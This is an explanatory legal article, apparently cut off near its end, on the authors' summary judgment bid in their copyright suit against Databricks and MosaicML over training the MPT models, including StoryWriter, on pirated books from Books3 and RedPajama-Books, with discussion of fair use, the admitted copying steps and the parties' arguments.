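# The authors' bid for summary judgment against Databricks and MosaicML over AI training on their books

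## The lawsuit and the copyright rules behind it

*In re Mosaic LLM Litigation* is a copyright suit in the federal district court in San Francisco. Five authors sued MosaicML and its parent company, Databricks, for copying their books to build large language models, which generate text in response to prompts. At the end of June 2026 the authors asked Judge Charles Breyer for summary judgment, a ruling without trial that is available when no material fact is in genuine dispute and the law favors the side asking for it. They want him to rule that the copying was direct infringement, meaning that the companies themselves violated the authors' exclusive rights, and that fair use does not excuse it. Fair use is a defense under section 107 of the US Copyright Act that permits some unlicensed copying after a court weighs four factors. The companies filed a cross-motion, their own request for summary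 judgment, arguing that their copying was fair use. As of 6 December 2026 Judge Breyer has not ruled on either motion. The hearing is on 18 December.

When the motions came in, Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks AI copyright suits, counted only four that had reached summary judgment, including this one, apart from an older case already on appeal. Two of the others, *Kadrey v. Meta* and *Bartz v. Anthropic*, are in the same district as the Mosaic case. In June 2025 the judges in both held that training a language model on books was transformative and that the authors had failed to show market harm, according to *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs Is Fair Use*, published by Fenwick, the law firm for Databricks and MosaicML. One district judge's decision does not bind another, so Judge Breyer is free to disagree with either.

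### The parties and the claims

Stewart O'Nan, Abdi Nazemian and Brian Keene filed the first suit in March 2024. Their *Complaint* (2024) lists O'Nan's *Last Night at the Lobster*, Nazemian's *Like a Love Story* and Keene's *Ghost Walk* as examples of books in which they own registered copyrights. Rebecca Makkai and Jason Reynolds brought a nearly identical suit that May. All five are suing for themselves and for a proposed class of other copyright owners.

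MosaicML started in 2020, making tools for training AI models. In May and June 2023 it released its own MPT models: MPT-7B, MPT-30B, and MPT-7B-StoryWriter-65k+, a variant for fiction. Databricks, a San Francisco software company that helps businesses train their own models, bought MosaicML in July 2023 and absorbed it. On 27 March 2024 it announced another series, DBRX. MosaicML had trained the MPT models before the purchase, so the claim that Databricks itself copied books rests on what its staff did afterwards.

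The first complaints had two claims, direct infringement against MosaicML and vicarious infringement against Databricks. The version now in force, the second amended consolidated complaint of 21 January 2026, has four:

- Direct infringement, against MosaicML and now also against Databricks.
- Vicarious infringement, against Databricks. The authors have kept this claim from 2024. A company is liable in this way if it had the right and ability to control someone else's infringement and profited directly from it.
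- Contributory infringement, against both companies, for helping third parties to infringe.
- Inducement of infringement, against both companies, for encouraging third parties to infringe.

The contributory and inducement claims concern datasets that reached outsiders. In *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Modify Scheduling Order* (2025), Databricks and MosaicML acknowledged that they had handed over more than 100 documents about making datasets containing pirated books available to certain third parties. They have since denied that MosaicML "distributed" datasets to its customers but admitted streaming certain training data from cloud storage. Much of the detail is under seal. The vicarious, contributory and inducement claims all depend on someone having infringed directly, which is the question in the June motions.

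### From the first complaint to the hearing

The court took up fair use early at the companies' request. In 2024 they proposed a schedule that put fair use before class certification (the decision whether the five authors may sue on behalf of a class), since a ruling in the companies' favor could end the whole case. The authors objected. In a filing that Databricks later quoted, they disputed that fair use "is suitable for resolution via dispositive motion practice", meaning on written filings before trial. The court adopted the companies' schedule, and in June 2026 the authors themselves filed a dispositive motion on fair use.

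The main dates are these:

- **8 March 2024:** O'Nan, Nazemian and Keene sue.
- **2 May 2024:** Makkai and Reynolds sue.
- **December 2024:** The court consolidates the two suits.
- **31 December 2025:** Judge Breyer resets the timetable for fair use and the authors' copyright claims. In the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion to Amend the Scheduling Order* (2025), fact discovery closes on 5 January 2026, expert discovery on 11 May, and summary judgment motions are due on 8 June.
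- **21 January 2026:** The authors file their present complaint. Judge Breyer, who had dismissed an earlier claim over DBRX, lets the new one proceed in April.
- **11 May 2026:** The companies file their answer.
- **End of June 2026:** Both sides move for summary judgment, some three weeks after the date in the December timetable. The motions are docket entries 321 and 324, with a corrected version at 379.
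- **27 August 2026:** Outside groups submit briefs.
- **15 October 2026:** The clerk moves the hearing from 30 October to 18 December.

Databricks' *Defendants' Answer to Second Amended Consolidated Complaint* (2026), dated 11 May, narrowed the factual dispute considerably. In it, the companies admitted that MosaicML downloaded two collections, Books3 and RedPajama-Books. Books3 is a dataset of about 196,000 books taken from a pirate library and circulated for training language models. RedPajama-Books, which the authors allege includes Books3, is the "Books" part of a dataset that the company Together AI released in April 2023. The companies also admitted that MosaicML trained the MPT models on RedPajama-Books, but they called all of this fair use.

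The August submissions are amicus briefs, which non-parties file to inform the court. Two groups support the companies. Trade associations and advocates, including CCIA and NetChoice, filed the *Brief of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, A.I. Progress, Inc* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a civil liberties organization, filed with the tech-industry coalition Chamber of Progress. They argue that the authors want to add a test to copyright law, under which fair use would depend on where the training data came from, and to count competition from works that do not infringe. The News/Media Alliance and two publishers' associations oppose the companies, arguing that they copied books for their expressive content and for the same purpose as the originals, and created substitutes for them. Few of these filers are disinterested, since many of Chamber of Progress's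 partners develop or sell generative AI and the publishers' groups represent businesses that license text.

*Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (PayAuthors, 2026) lists the matters set for 18 December: the cross-motions, nine requests for leave to file amicus briefs, and two motions to exclude the testimony of Shawn Shan and Mark Seeley. Judge Breyer has not yet decided whether to accept the amicus briefs. The hearing will be by video only, and the public may watch. The clerk gave no reason for the seven-week delay. There is no trial date.

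### How training on text works

A language model is essentially a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. MPT-7B has about seven billion of them and MPT-30B about thirty billion. To set the weights, engineers first gather text, store copies of it, and convert it into tokens, which are numbered words or pieces of words. The training software takes a stretch of this text and uses the current weights to compute a probability for every token that might come next. It then compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts each weight slightly to make that token more probable. After a huge number of these steps, the model predicts well even on text that was not in its training data, and it can produce new text by adding one probable token after another. A developer can then train the model further on a narrower collection, which is called fine-tuning.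 MosaicML did this with fiction from Books3 to make StoryWriter. Training produces a file of weights, which does not contain the books as readable files, although models can memorize and reproduce passages.

Each side describes this computation in terms that help its case. The authors wrote in their *Complaint* that the weights are "entirely and uniquely derived from the protected expression in the training dataset", and that a model generates text to imitate that expression. The companies admitted in their answer only that training involves "identifying patterns and relationships in training data", and denied that their models came to approximate anyone's protected expression. The wording matters legally because copyright protects an author's expression but not ideas, facts or the general workings of language. If training extracts only those unprotected elements, the companies can present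 the copying as a step toward something that copyright never covered. That argument is harder to make if a novel's value as training data lies in how its author wrote it.

Downloading a dataset makes a copy of every book in it, and so does moving the dataset to cloud storage, regardless of what the model's weights contain.

### What the authors have to prove

To prove direct infringement, a plaintiff must show that it owns a valid copyright in the work and that the defendant violated at least one of the exclusive rights that come with it. Under section 106 of the Copyright Act, those are the rights to reproduce the work, adapt it, distribute copies, and perform or display it in public. Reproduction is the important one in this case. Judge Breyer, quoting the appeals court above him, wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions to Dismiss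 and Strike* (2026) that "direct infringement requires copying of a protected work by the defendant."

Copyright ownership is usually proved with documents. A registration certificate obtained within five years of publication counts as initial proof of a valid copyright, and the other side must then produce a reason to doubt it. In their May answer, Databricks and MosaicML denied the authors' statements about their copyrights for lack of knowledge, which is standard at that stage. They also reserved the defense that some works might be unregistered or in the public domain.

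Copyright infringement does not require intent, so a company that copied a book in the honest belief that it was allowed to has still infringed, unless a defense applies. Good faith can lower the damages, and Databricks and MosaicML have pleaded it for that purpose.

Because the defendants admit the downloading and training, the authors have fairly little left to prove about the MPT models, and most of the dispute is over the defense.

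### The four factors of fair use

Congress listed four factors in section 107 for courts to consider:

1. **The purpose and character of the use**, including whether it is commercial. Here courts ask whether the use is transformative, meaning that it has a further purpose or a different character from the original.
2. **The nature of the copyrighted work.** Fiction and other creative writing get more protection than factual writing, which helps novelists.
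3. **The amount taken**, relative to the whole work. Copying all of a book counts against the copier, though less so if the purpose required all of it.
4. **The effect on the market** for the work or on its value. Lost sales are the plainest case. The authors in the AI suits also press a newer theory, market dilution, by which a model harms authors by flooding their market with competing text even if none of it copies their books.

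*Does Using In-Copyright Works as Training Data Infringe*, in Communications of the ACM, explains that judges analyze each fair use factor and then weigh them together, and that since the Supreme Court's 1994 decision in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose*, they have given considerable weight to whether the purpose is transformative. A finding on the first factor also affects the fourth. A rap parody of a pop song, for example, has a different purpose from the song, so few people would buy it as a replacement. The parties disagree about, among other things, whether that link holds for a model that can write fiction.

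A court weighed the fair use factors in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), in which thirteen authors had sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria held the use fair. He decided the second factor for the authors and the other three for Meta, even though Meta had copied whole books. Yet in the same opinion, he expected that AI companies would generally have to pay copyright holders to avoid liability. He ruled against the authors because of the evidence they had presented, writing that courts "must decide cases based on the evidence presented by the parties."

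That is a little surprising, because fair use is an affirmative defense, which the side that copied has to prove. In *Campbell*, the Supreme Court applied this burden to evidence about markets as well. The companies wrote in their answer that they did not concede any burden of proof by pleading fair use, but this is boilerplate and unlikely to change anything. Still, *Kadrey* shows that once a judge finds a use highly transformative, plaintiffs who bring little evidence of market harm can lose, even though the burden of proof is formally on the other side. Fenwick described the *Kadrey* opinion as a roadmap for later authors who want to pursue the market theory that failed there. The opinion had been available for about a year when the Mosaic authors filed their motion.

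### Ruling without a trial, and why both motions can fail

Rule 56 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge grant summary judgment, deciding a claim without a trial, when there is no genuine dispute of material fact for a jury to settle. A fact is material if it could change the outcome under the governing law, and a dispute about it is genuine if a reasonable jury could side with either party. The judge may not weigh the evidence or decide which witness is more believable. The judge must read the record in the light most favorable to the side opposing the motion, and may grant the motion only if the moving side still wins.

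Each side's burden at summary judgment depends on who would bear the burden of proof at trial. The authors would have to prove infringement, so to win on it now they must show that the evidence establishes both elements beyond reasonable dispute. The companies would have to prove fair use, so they have the harder task in their own motion, while the authors can attack the defense by pointing to gaps in the companies' proof. But a gap on one factor will not necessarily defeat the defense, because fair use is a balance of factors and no single one is required.

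Fair use is better suited to summary judgment than the authors suggested in 2024. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court treated the ultimate question of whether a use is fair as a legal one for the judge. Juries decide disputed underlying facts, such as how much a use harmed a market. If both sides accept the same facts and disagree only about whether those facts make the use fair, Judge Breyer can decide the defense without a jury.

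Both sides say no trial is necessary, but the judge could deny both motions. He cannot grant both on the same issue, and he must consider each separately, giving the benefit of the doubt to the side opposing it. Suppose an economist for the authors testified that machine-written novels were cutting into sales of human-written ones, and an economist for the companies testified that they had no measurable effect. On the companies' motion, Judge Breyer would have to assume that a jury might believe the authors' economist. On the authors' motion, he would have to assume that a jury might believe the companies' economist. If the fourth factor could decide the outcome, the other side's testimony would be enough to defeat each motion, and the question would go to trial.

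A judge can also decide only some of the issues, for instance by ruling that the copies infringe unless fair use excuses them and leaving that defense for trial. The authors have asked only for partial summary judgment, so even a complete win on their motion would leave the amount of damages undecided.

A judge can also revisit a denial of summary judgment. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a suit over an AI search tool for lawyers, a federal judge in Delaware largely denied Thomson Reuters's motions on infringement and fair use in 2023 and sent the case toward trial. Shortly before the August 2024 trial date, the judge reviewed the material again, decided that the earlier ruling had not gone far enough, postponed the trial and invited new motions. In February 2025, Thomson Reuters won most of its motion on direct infringement.

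The outcome of the Mosaic motions may depend heavily on the requests to exclude Shan and Seeley, because excluded expert testimony cannot create a genuine dispute. If a disagreement over a material fact rests on one of those witnesses alone, excluding that witness would remove the need for a trial on that fact.

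## How the books were copied and used to train the MPT models

People outside MosaicML copied the books from a pirate library, converted them to plain text and put them in datasets that anyone could download. By April 2023, MosaicML could get the books both as Books3 and as part of RedPajama.

### From a pirate library to RedPajama-Books

The pirate library was Bibliotik, a private tracker (a members-only site for trading files) used mostly for ebooks. In 2020 the developer Shawn Presser announced Books3, a plain-text version of Bibliotik's contents, and an online archive called The Eye hosted the files. *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) publicly described Books3 as derived from "a copy of the contents of the Bibliotik private tracker" more than a year before MosaicML trained on the books.

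Books3 is one of 22 text datasets in The Pile, a collection that the research group EleutherAI assembled for training language models. According to *The Pile* (2021), Books3 takes up about 101 of the collection's 825 gibibytes, and its files average about 538 kibibytes, which implies some 196,600 books. EleutherAI also gave the books extra weight, so one full pass over The Pile goes through Books3 one and a half times. The average Books3 file is about ninety times as long as the average document in The Pile, which helps explain why developers wanted it. Most web pages are short, and a model needs long texts to learn how passages thousands of words apart relate.

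Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, offered Books3 as a separate download until October 2023, when it took the files down and posted a notice that the dataset was "defunct and no longer accessible due to reported copyright infringement". By then MosaicML had finished training the MPT models.

Together AI built RedPajama to recreate the training data of Meta's LLaMA model, and many developers used it. Its makers wrote in *RedPajama* (2024) that their datasets had become "a central building block" for many of the strongest open models.

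Much of the authors' case on the MPT models depends on RedPajama-Books containing Books3. Their lawyers wrote in the Saveri Law Firm's *Databricks, Inc. Accused of Copyright Infringement* that RedPajama's own page on Hugging Face identified the "Books" part as a copy of Books3. That is one side's account, but *Two are better than one* (2024), a paper on handling longer texts, gives it some outside support. The paper built a training set from RedPajama and left "S3", almost certainly Books3, out of its books "due to copyright issues". Some books remained after the removal, so RedPajama-Books was probably not Books3 alone.

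Books3 and RedPajama-Books are also similar in size. English prose takes up roughly four bytes per token, so Books3 should come to about 27 billion tokens, and MosaicML counted 26 billion in RedPajama-Books. This similarity is only circumstantial evidence, but anyone with both sets of files could settle the matter by comparing them.

### What the companies admit, deny and keep under seal

The answer that Databricks and MosaicML filed on 11 May 2026 covers most of what happened next. The public version has many redactions.

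| Matter | The companies' position |
|---|---|
| MosaicML downloaded RedPajama-Books and Books3 | Admitted |
| MosaicML copied both into cloud storage, including at Amazon (AWS) and Oracle (OCI) | Admitted |
| MosaicML trained MPT-7B, MPT-30B and StoryWriter on RedPajama-Books | Admitted |
| MosaicML fine-tuned StoryWriter on a filtered fiction subset of Books3 | Admitted |
| The companies neither asked the authors' permission nor paid them | Admitted for RedPajama and The Pile |
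| RedPajama-Books contains Books3 | Not admitted |
| MosaicML used a "trove of pirated books" for its own benefit | Denied |
| MosaicML distributed datasets to its customers | Denied |
| The companies streamed certain training data from cloud storage | Admitted, with part of the sentence redacted |
| Why the companies obtained RedPajama | Redacted, but described as fair use |
| Other things MosaicML did with the data | Redacted, but described as fair use |

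The companies admitted only that Together AI had released a dataset with a subset called "Books" in response to the complaint's paragraph on the contents of RedPajama-Books. They pleaded lack of knowledge about the rest of that paragraph, as they did about the authors' copyrights. This does not mean that they have evidence against those allegations.

Their reference to The Pile is a little odd, because MosaicML's published lists of training data for the MPT models do not include it. They may have used The Pile for something else, such as experiments, or they may only have meant Books3, which many people downloaded as part of The Pile.

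MosaicML sold access to a platform on which customers trained models on their own data. The authors' lawyers allege that MosaicML and Databricks also passed the books to "an untold number" of customers. The companies' denial about customers is narrower than it looks. Right after it, they admit that MosaicML did something else, which is redacted. Elsewhere they admit to streaming, which means sending data in small pieces while a training run is using it. The public text does not show who received the stream. If customers did, part of the dispute is over the word "distributed", since a customer's machines would end up with copies of the text even if nobody sent the customer a complete file.

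Other redactions cover further copying by MosaicML itself. The authors described it in *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion to Modify Scheduling Order* (2025), filed in November 2025 when they wanted to amend their complaint. They said their earlier complaint had focused on RedPajama because public information pointed to it, and that they had since found evidence of two other acts by MosaicML employees. The descriptions of both acts are blacked out. The evidence they cited includes internal documents and testimony from Hanlin Tang, MosaicML's chief technology officer, and Jonathan Frankle, its chief scientist. Both testified on the company's behalf as designated corporate witnesses. The authors also wanted to question five outside parties, including Amazon.

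Judge Breyer can read the sealed material, so these gaps limit the public's conclusions much more than his. MosaicML disclosed its most direct use of Books3 on the day it released StoryWriter, when it named the dataset as the model's source.

### From download to training run

The companies obtained RedPajama in April 2023, the month it was released, and MosaicML dated MPT-7B to 5 May. The main training run cost about $200,000 and took nine and a half days on 440 GPUs, the chips that do the computation, so it must have begun by about 25 April. MosaicML wrote in its launch announcement, *Introducing MPT-7B*, now on the website of its parent company, Databricks, that a small team had built the models "in only a few weeks", including the time to prepare the data.

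Between the download and the training, the text went through several more steps, most of which made new copies:

1. MosaicML converted the text to the format of StreamingDataset, its own software for feeding data to a training run.
2. It put the converted files in object storage, which is rented space on a cloud company's servers.
3. During training, the software fetched the files piece by piece and sent them to the machines with the GPUs. This saved MosaicML from having to load the whole dataset onto those machines before starting.
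4. Each machine held its piece of text in memory while it computed the changes to the model's weights.

MPT-30B required more moves because MosaicML trained it over two months, switching between groups of GPUs as they became available. In Databricks' June 2023 announcement, *MPT-30B*, MosaicML thanked Oracle's cloud service for hosting the GPUs that completed the main phase, and another provider, CoreWeave, for hosting those used in the last phase. That probably explains why the companies admit to copies at Oracle as well as Amazon. The text must have reached CoreWeave's machines too, even if it was only streamed there.

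The authors alleged that if a dataset contains unlawfully obtained books, each step of this process may infringe copyright. The companies deny that. One unauthorized copy is enough for liability, but the extra copies mean the companies need a defense for downloading and storing the books as well as for training on them.

### The share of books in the training data

MosaicML trained MPT-7B on one trillion tokens from ten sources. Its model card, a page of documentation that developers publish with a model, has the full list. These are the figures from MosaicML's *MPT-7B* card, where a "pass" means going through everything in a source once:

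| Source | Share of training | Tokens used | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| mC4, web pages in English | 33% | 330 billion | 0.14 |
| C4, web pages with near-duplicates removed | 29.9% | 299 billion | 2.98 |
| RedPajama, web pages | 10% | 100 billion | 0.11 |
| The Stack, computer code | 10% | 100 billion | 0.22 |
| RedPajama, Wikipedia | 4% | 40 billion | 8.21 |
| The Stack, Markdown documents | 3.5% | 35 billion | 0.33 |
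| S2ORC, academic papers | 3.3% | 33 billion | 0.68 |
| **RedPajama-Books** | **3%** | **30 billion** | **1.15** |
| RedPajama, scientific preprints | 1.9% | 19 billion | 0.68 |
| RedPajama, StackExchange questions and answers | 1.4% | 14 billion | 0.68 |

The companies can cite the books' 3% share of the training data to describe MPT-7B as a general model that learned mostly from web pages and code. The plaintiffs can point out that MosaicML used the books more thoroughly than most of the other sources. It went through the books more than once, but through only about a ninth of RedPajama's web pages and about a seventh of mC4. Only Wikipedia and C4 got more passes than the books.

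MosaicML's *mpt-30b* card also lists 26.02 billion tokens in RedPajama-Books, a 3% share and 1.15 passes. In their answer, the companies are more guarded about MPT-30B, admitting in one paragraph that "portions of" RedPajama-Books went into its training data. If they mean to suggest that some of the books were left out, that is hard to reconcile with the card, because a run that makes 1.15 passes over a dataset would normally cover all of it.

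### How many times training covered one book

MosaicML set books at 3% of one trillion training tokens, or 30 billion. The collection had 26.02 billion tokens, so training took about 1.15 passes through it (30 ÷ 26.02).

A novel of 130,000 tokens, about the average length for Books3, made up about 64 of the 2,048-token stretches that MosaicML trained on. At each step the software drew 1,760 stretches from all ten sources, with about 53 on average coming from the books. The novel's stretches were scattered across the run's roughly 277,000 steps. All 64 came up once during the first full pass over the books. The run then continued for another 15% of a pass, in which about ten of the 64 would have come up again if the repeats were spread evenly.

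The software makes one prediction per token, so it made about 150,000 predictions for this novel, or roughly one in every seven million of the trillion it made in the whole run. A single book therefore had very little influence on MPT-7B, but MosaicML copied the entire novel and trained the model on all of it.

MosaicML trained MPT-30B from scratch, which put the same novel through another 1.15 passes. In a final stage, it trained the model on 50 billion tokens in longer stretches, deliberately picking long documents from the same ten sources. Books are among the longest documents in the mix, so some were probably used again.

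MosaicML did something similar with another model, MPT-7B-8k. According to its *MPT-7B-8k* (2023) card, it trained MPT-7B on 500 billion more tokens to handle longer texts. It selected 11 billion tokens from RedPajama-Books and trained on them two and a half times, which raised the share of books from 3% to 5.5%. Counting the original run, the model was trained on a passage in that selection between three and four times. The card is dated 18 July 2023, one day before Databricks announced that it had completed its purchase of MosaicML. In their answer, the companies admit that Databricks released "certain MPT models" without identifying them, and they do not name MPT-7B-8k in the readable parts.

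MosaicML also made instruction-following and chat versions of MPT-7B. It started with the weights from the training run that included RedPajama-Books and fine-tuned them on collections of instructions and conversations, not books.

### Why StoryWriter matters more to the authors

StoryWriter is the only model for which MosaicML deliberately selected fiction. In its model card, *MPT-7B-StoryWriter-65k+* (2023), MosaicML described it as designed "to read and write fictional stories" of great length. MosaicML fine-tuned it only on fiction from Books3, after the main training run on RedPajama-Books, so a novel in both datasets was used in both stages, from two separately downloaded copies.

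The second stage was small, taking 2,500 steps and about two days on eight GPUs. In the announcement, Databricks put the cost of each fine-tuned model at between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars. MosaicML published neither the total number of tokens nor the size of the fiction subset, so outsiders can't work out how many times the model was trained on a given novel. Each GPU handled one excerpt of about 65,000 tokens at a time, so eight GPUs over 2,500 steps would process at least roughly 1.3 billion tokens. That is about the length of 10,000 average books from Books3, and far less than the 30 billion tokens of books in the first stage.

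The length of the excerpts may matter more than the total. For MPT-7B, MosaicML had cut books into excerpts of 2,048 tokens, or a few pages each. A 65,000-token excerpt can hold nearly all of a short novel such as *The Great Gatsby*, which is just under 68,000 tokens. The training method was the same, but a prediction near the end of an excerpt could now draw on almost everything that had happened in the story. The authors can argue that this training uses plot, character and narrative voice, not just general patterns of English.

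StoryWriter also avoids some of the difficulties with the other two models. The companies admit using Books3 directly, so the authors do not need to prove that RedPajama-Books contained it. The companies also cannot point to a mix in which books were only 3%. They have conceded, speaking of language models in general, that books from the last hundred years may be high-quality training data "depending on the intended function" of the model, which is hard to dispute for a model intended to write stories. All five authors write fiction, so of the three models, StoryWriter produces the output most like their own work. This similarity bears on two of the fair use factors, the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market.

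The companies can reasonably reply that StoryWriter was mainly a technical demonstration. At the time, most open models could handle only a few thousand tokens. MosaicML wrote in the announcement that it was releasing StoryWriter "to show off this capability" and to get people thinking about uses for such long inputs. A model that can take in a whole novel can also take in a long contract or report, although MosaicML did not train StoryWriter on either.

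To demonstrate StoryWriter, MosaicML gave it the full text of *The Great Gatsby*, followed by the word "Epilogue", and published one of the results. In it, the narrator learns that Gatsby is dead, takes the last train to West Egg and sorts through his old letters, and then reads that someone has seen Gatsby in New York. The passage imitates the form of an ending reasonably well but makes little sense as a story. The novel has been in the public domain in the United States since 2021, so MosaicML was free to use it. Still, the example shows that the company expected people to use the model to continue novels.

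MosaicML released StoryWriter for free under the Apache 2.0 license, which permits commercial use. It added a disclaimer that the license was not legal advice and that users should consult an attorney before using the model commercially. MosaicML had considered data licensing for another version of MPT-7B, which was designed to follow instructions. It wrote that it liked one dataset's commercial license and had expanded the collection while keeping such a license. By late June 2023, MPT-7B and its three variants had been downloaded more than three million times. MosaicML did not report how many of those downloads were StoryWriter.

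## The authors' case for judgment on direct infringement

The five authors have made their case to Judge Breyer in a motion for partial summary judgment and a later opposition to the companies' motion. The two filings seem to concern different copying. In a footnote to the Association of American Publishers' *Motion for Leave to File an Amici Curiae Brief* (2026), the publishers' groups that oppose the companies support the authors' motion on claims "as to reproduction in connection with unauthorized acquisitions of training content and distribution". They then discuss training only as a reason to deny the companies' motion.

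So the authors are apparently asking for a ruling on how the companies got the books and whom they passed them to, and contesting the training itself mainly in defense. The footnote could also mean that the publishers support only part of a broader motion. But the narrower reading fits the Electronic Frontier Foundation's brief, which cites the authors' motion for its argument about pirated copies and their opposition for nearly everything else.

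### What the authors want the judge to declare

On that reading, the authors want Judge Breyer to rule that acquiring their books without permission infringed their right of reproduction, that passing them on infringed their right of distribution, and that neither was fair use. He has not certified a class, so the ruling would cover only the five named authors' books, not everything in Books3.

The request depends little on any particular model. If downloading *Ghost Walk* was infringement, MosaicML infringed on the day it downloaded the book, whether or not anyone later trained MPT-7B. StoryWriter, the model MosaicML fine-tuned on fiction, therefore matters less to the authors' own motion than to their opposition, where they have to explain why training on novels was unfair.

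MosaicML is the main target because it downloaded the books before Databricks bought it. The direct claim against Databricks concerns copying during the development of DBRX. Judge Breyer allowed that claim to proceed only in April, about two months before the motions. The publishers' footnote does not distinguish between the two companies.

Even if the authors win everything they ask for, a jury would still have to decide how much the companies owe and whether they infringed willfully, which would raise the maximum award. The claims that the companies are responsible for other people's infringement would also remain for trial. So would the dispute over the training, unless the judge rules on it when he decides the companies' motion.

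The authors have good reasons to keep their motion narrow. Two judges in the same district have found training on books highly transformative, and a motion that challenged the training itself would risk a third such ruling. It would also depend on competing expert testimony, whereas the companies have admitted most of the facts about the downloading.

Courts in earlier cases have also treated different acts of copying differently. In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup held that training was fair use but refused to excuse the pirated copies that Anthropic kept in a central library. The authors in *Kadrey* moved for partial summary judgment and lost. In the *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Chhabria also granted Meta's cross-motion, but a separate claim that Meta had distributed books while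 downloading them over a file-sharing network remained in the case. Judge Breyer could likewise split his ruling, for example by siding with the authors on the downloads and with the companies on training.

### Proof of ownership and copying

Ownership should be easy to prove, since the authors say their copyrights are registered. Novelists usually grant a publisher the exclusive right to publish, but they can still sue. The Copyright Act lets a "beneficial owner" sue, which includes an author who gave up legal title in return for royalties.

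The companies' denial for lack of knowledge was enough for an answer in May, but to defeat a motion for summary judgment they would have to point to specific evidence, such as a faulty registration or a contract under which the author kept no interest in the book. The outside groups write about fair use and do not raise ownership. Their silence is only weak evidence that the companies have conceded ownership, because a trade association has little reason to care who owns a particular book such as *Last Night at the Lobster*.

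To prove copying, the authors have to show that MosaicML copied a dataset and that their books were in it. The companies have admitted that MosaicML copied both Books3 and RedPajama-Books. Those admissions don't cover individual titles, so the authors still need to match each registered book to a file. With the dataset, they can do this mostly by searching for the text.

The authors can win on the copying even if they never prove that RedPajama-Books contains Books3, because that proof would only establish a second set of copies of the same novels. Their lawyers at the Saveri Law Firm go too far when they write that MosaicML has "admitted" to training in a way that directly infringes, since MosaicML has admitted the training but denies that it was unlawful.

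The authors also avoid a difficulty that slowed *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a suit over a legal search tool. Ross had used material based on Thomson Reuters's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law, and Judge Bibas had to compare the texts one by one to decide which headnotes Ross had copied. He granted judgment on 2,243 of them but left a jury to decide whether some of the copyrights had expired. MosaicML downloaded complete novels, so there is no close question of similarity, and books by living authors from the last few decades are still in copyright. Bibas's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) also rejected Ross's fair use defense, so a copyright owner can win this kind of motion against an AI company. However, Ross's tool did not generate text, and it competed directly with Thomson Reuters's own service.

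According to the Association of American Publishers, the companies argue in their motion that their models neither reproduce the authors' books nor let anyone retrieve them. This may help their fair use defense, but it does not rebut the claim that MosaicML copied the books before and during training.

Distribution is harder to prove. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, requires proof that a copy reached someone else, so offering one is not enough. It also requires proof that the defendant itself caused the infringing act, rather than just running a system that someone else used. The companies' admission that they streamed some training data does not settle either point.

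If the two sides agree on who received the stream and what stayed on the recipient's machine, the judge can decide whether that legally counts as distribution. If they disagree about what happened, he would probably have to leave the question to a jury. The authors have had a fair chance to establish the facts. Chat GPT Is Eating the World reported that Magistrate Judge Lisa Cisneros let them question five witnesses beyond the usual limit of ten.

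### The argument against fair use

If the authors prove copying, the companies need fair use to excuse it. The authors' argument against that defense runs through both filings, and the groups on each side quote or describe most of its parts. Put as strongly as possible, it goes like this:

1. MosaicML took the novels from a pirate library's collection. The authors argue that a good purpose cannot make up for copies that nobody licensed or lawfully acquired (pages 2 and 13 of their motion).
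2. The companies used the novels for the purpose that novels already serve. The authors cite *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, in which the Supreme Court in 2023 refused to treat a use as transformative when it shared the original's purpose, and they quote MosaicML's own description of StoryWriter as a model for writing stories (pages 14 to 16 of their opposition).
3. Copyright exists to encourage people to create. A machine needs no such encouragement, so excusing the copying would work against the purpose of the law (pages 13 and 22).
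4. The models could replace the authors as writers, through what they call "an unmitigated flood of AI-generated books" (pages 20 to 22).
5. The companies could have paid for licenses (pages 24 and 25).

The other two fair use factors, the nature of the work and the amount taken, are less contested. In *Kadrey*, which had similar facts, Judge Chhabria counted the creative nature of the books against Meta but thought it reasonable to copy whole books to train a model.

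Unlike the rest, the first argument could succeed alone. If a pirated source rules out fair use, Judge Breyer can grant judgment on the downloads without deciding what a language model is for or whether it hurts book sales. The Electronic Frontier Foundation replies that in the passage of *Bartz* the authors cite, Judge Alsup only expressed doubts about pirated copies and did not decide the case on that basis. In its view, settled law treats a download from an unauthorized source as transformative if it serves a transformative purpose. It also accuses the authors of reviving a good-faith test. The authors anticipated that objection in their opposition and tried to make an argument that does not depend on what MosaicML's staff believed.

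If that rule fails, the authors need their other arguments, which are better suited to stopping the companies from winning summary judgment than to winning it for the authors. The fourth argument depends on predictions about readers and publishers, and a reasonable dispute about those predictions could stop either side from winning. The fifth depends on whether a company in 2023 could have bought the rights it needed. The second is easiest to make about StoryWriter. It is harder to make about MPT-7B, which also learned from code and academic papers, because a court could easily find that a general model has a purpose of its own.

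The third and last argument is mainly about what copyright is for. At first sight, it needs less evidence than the argument about markets.

### Whether copyright is only for human creation

The authors wrote that "the fundamental purpose of the Copyright Act" is "the incentive for human creation", in a passage that CCIA (2026) quotes. The reasoning is that a novel can take years to write but only seconds to copy, and many people could not afford to write one if anyone could copy it freely. Congress therefore gives authors exclusive rights that they can sell. Software doesn't need this incentive, because it will produce a story whether or not anyone owns the result. If the companies may copy novels without paying and use them to build something that replaces novelists, people will have less incentive to write.

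The authors cite *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a 2025 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, to support the premise about machines. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had tried to register a picture and listed a program, the "Creativity Machine", as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, and the court upheld the refusal. The Copyright Act ties the length of a copyright to the author's life and lets the author's heirs inherit certain rights, which makes little sense if the author is a program. The authors conclude from the decision that copyright protection requires a human author.

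They also quote *Kadrey*, in which Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta but warned that training models on copyrighted works would "undermine the incentive for human beings to create things the old-fashioned way".

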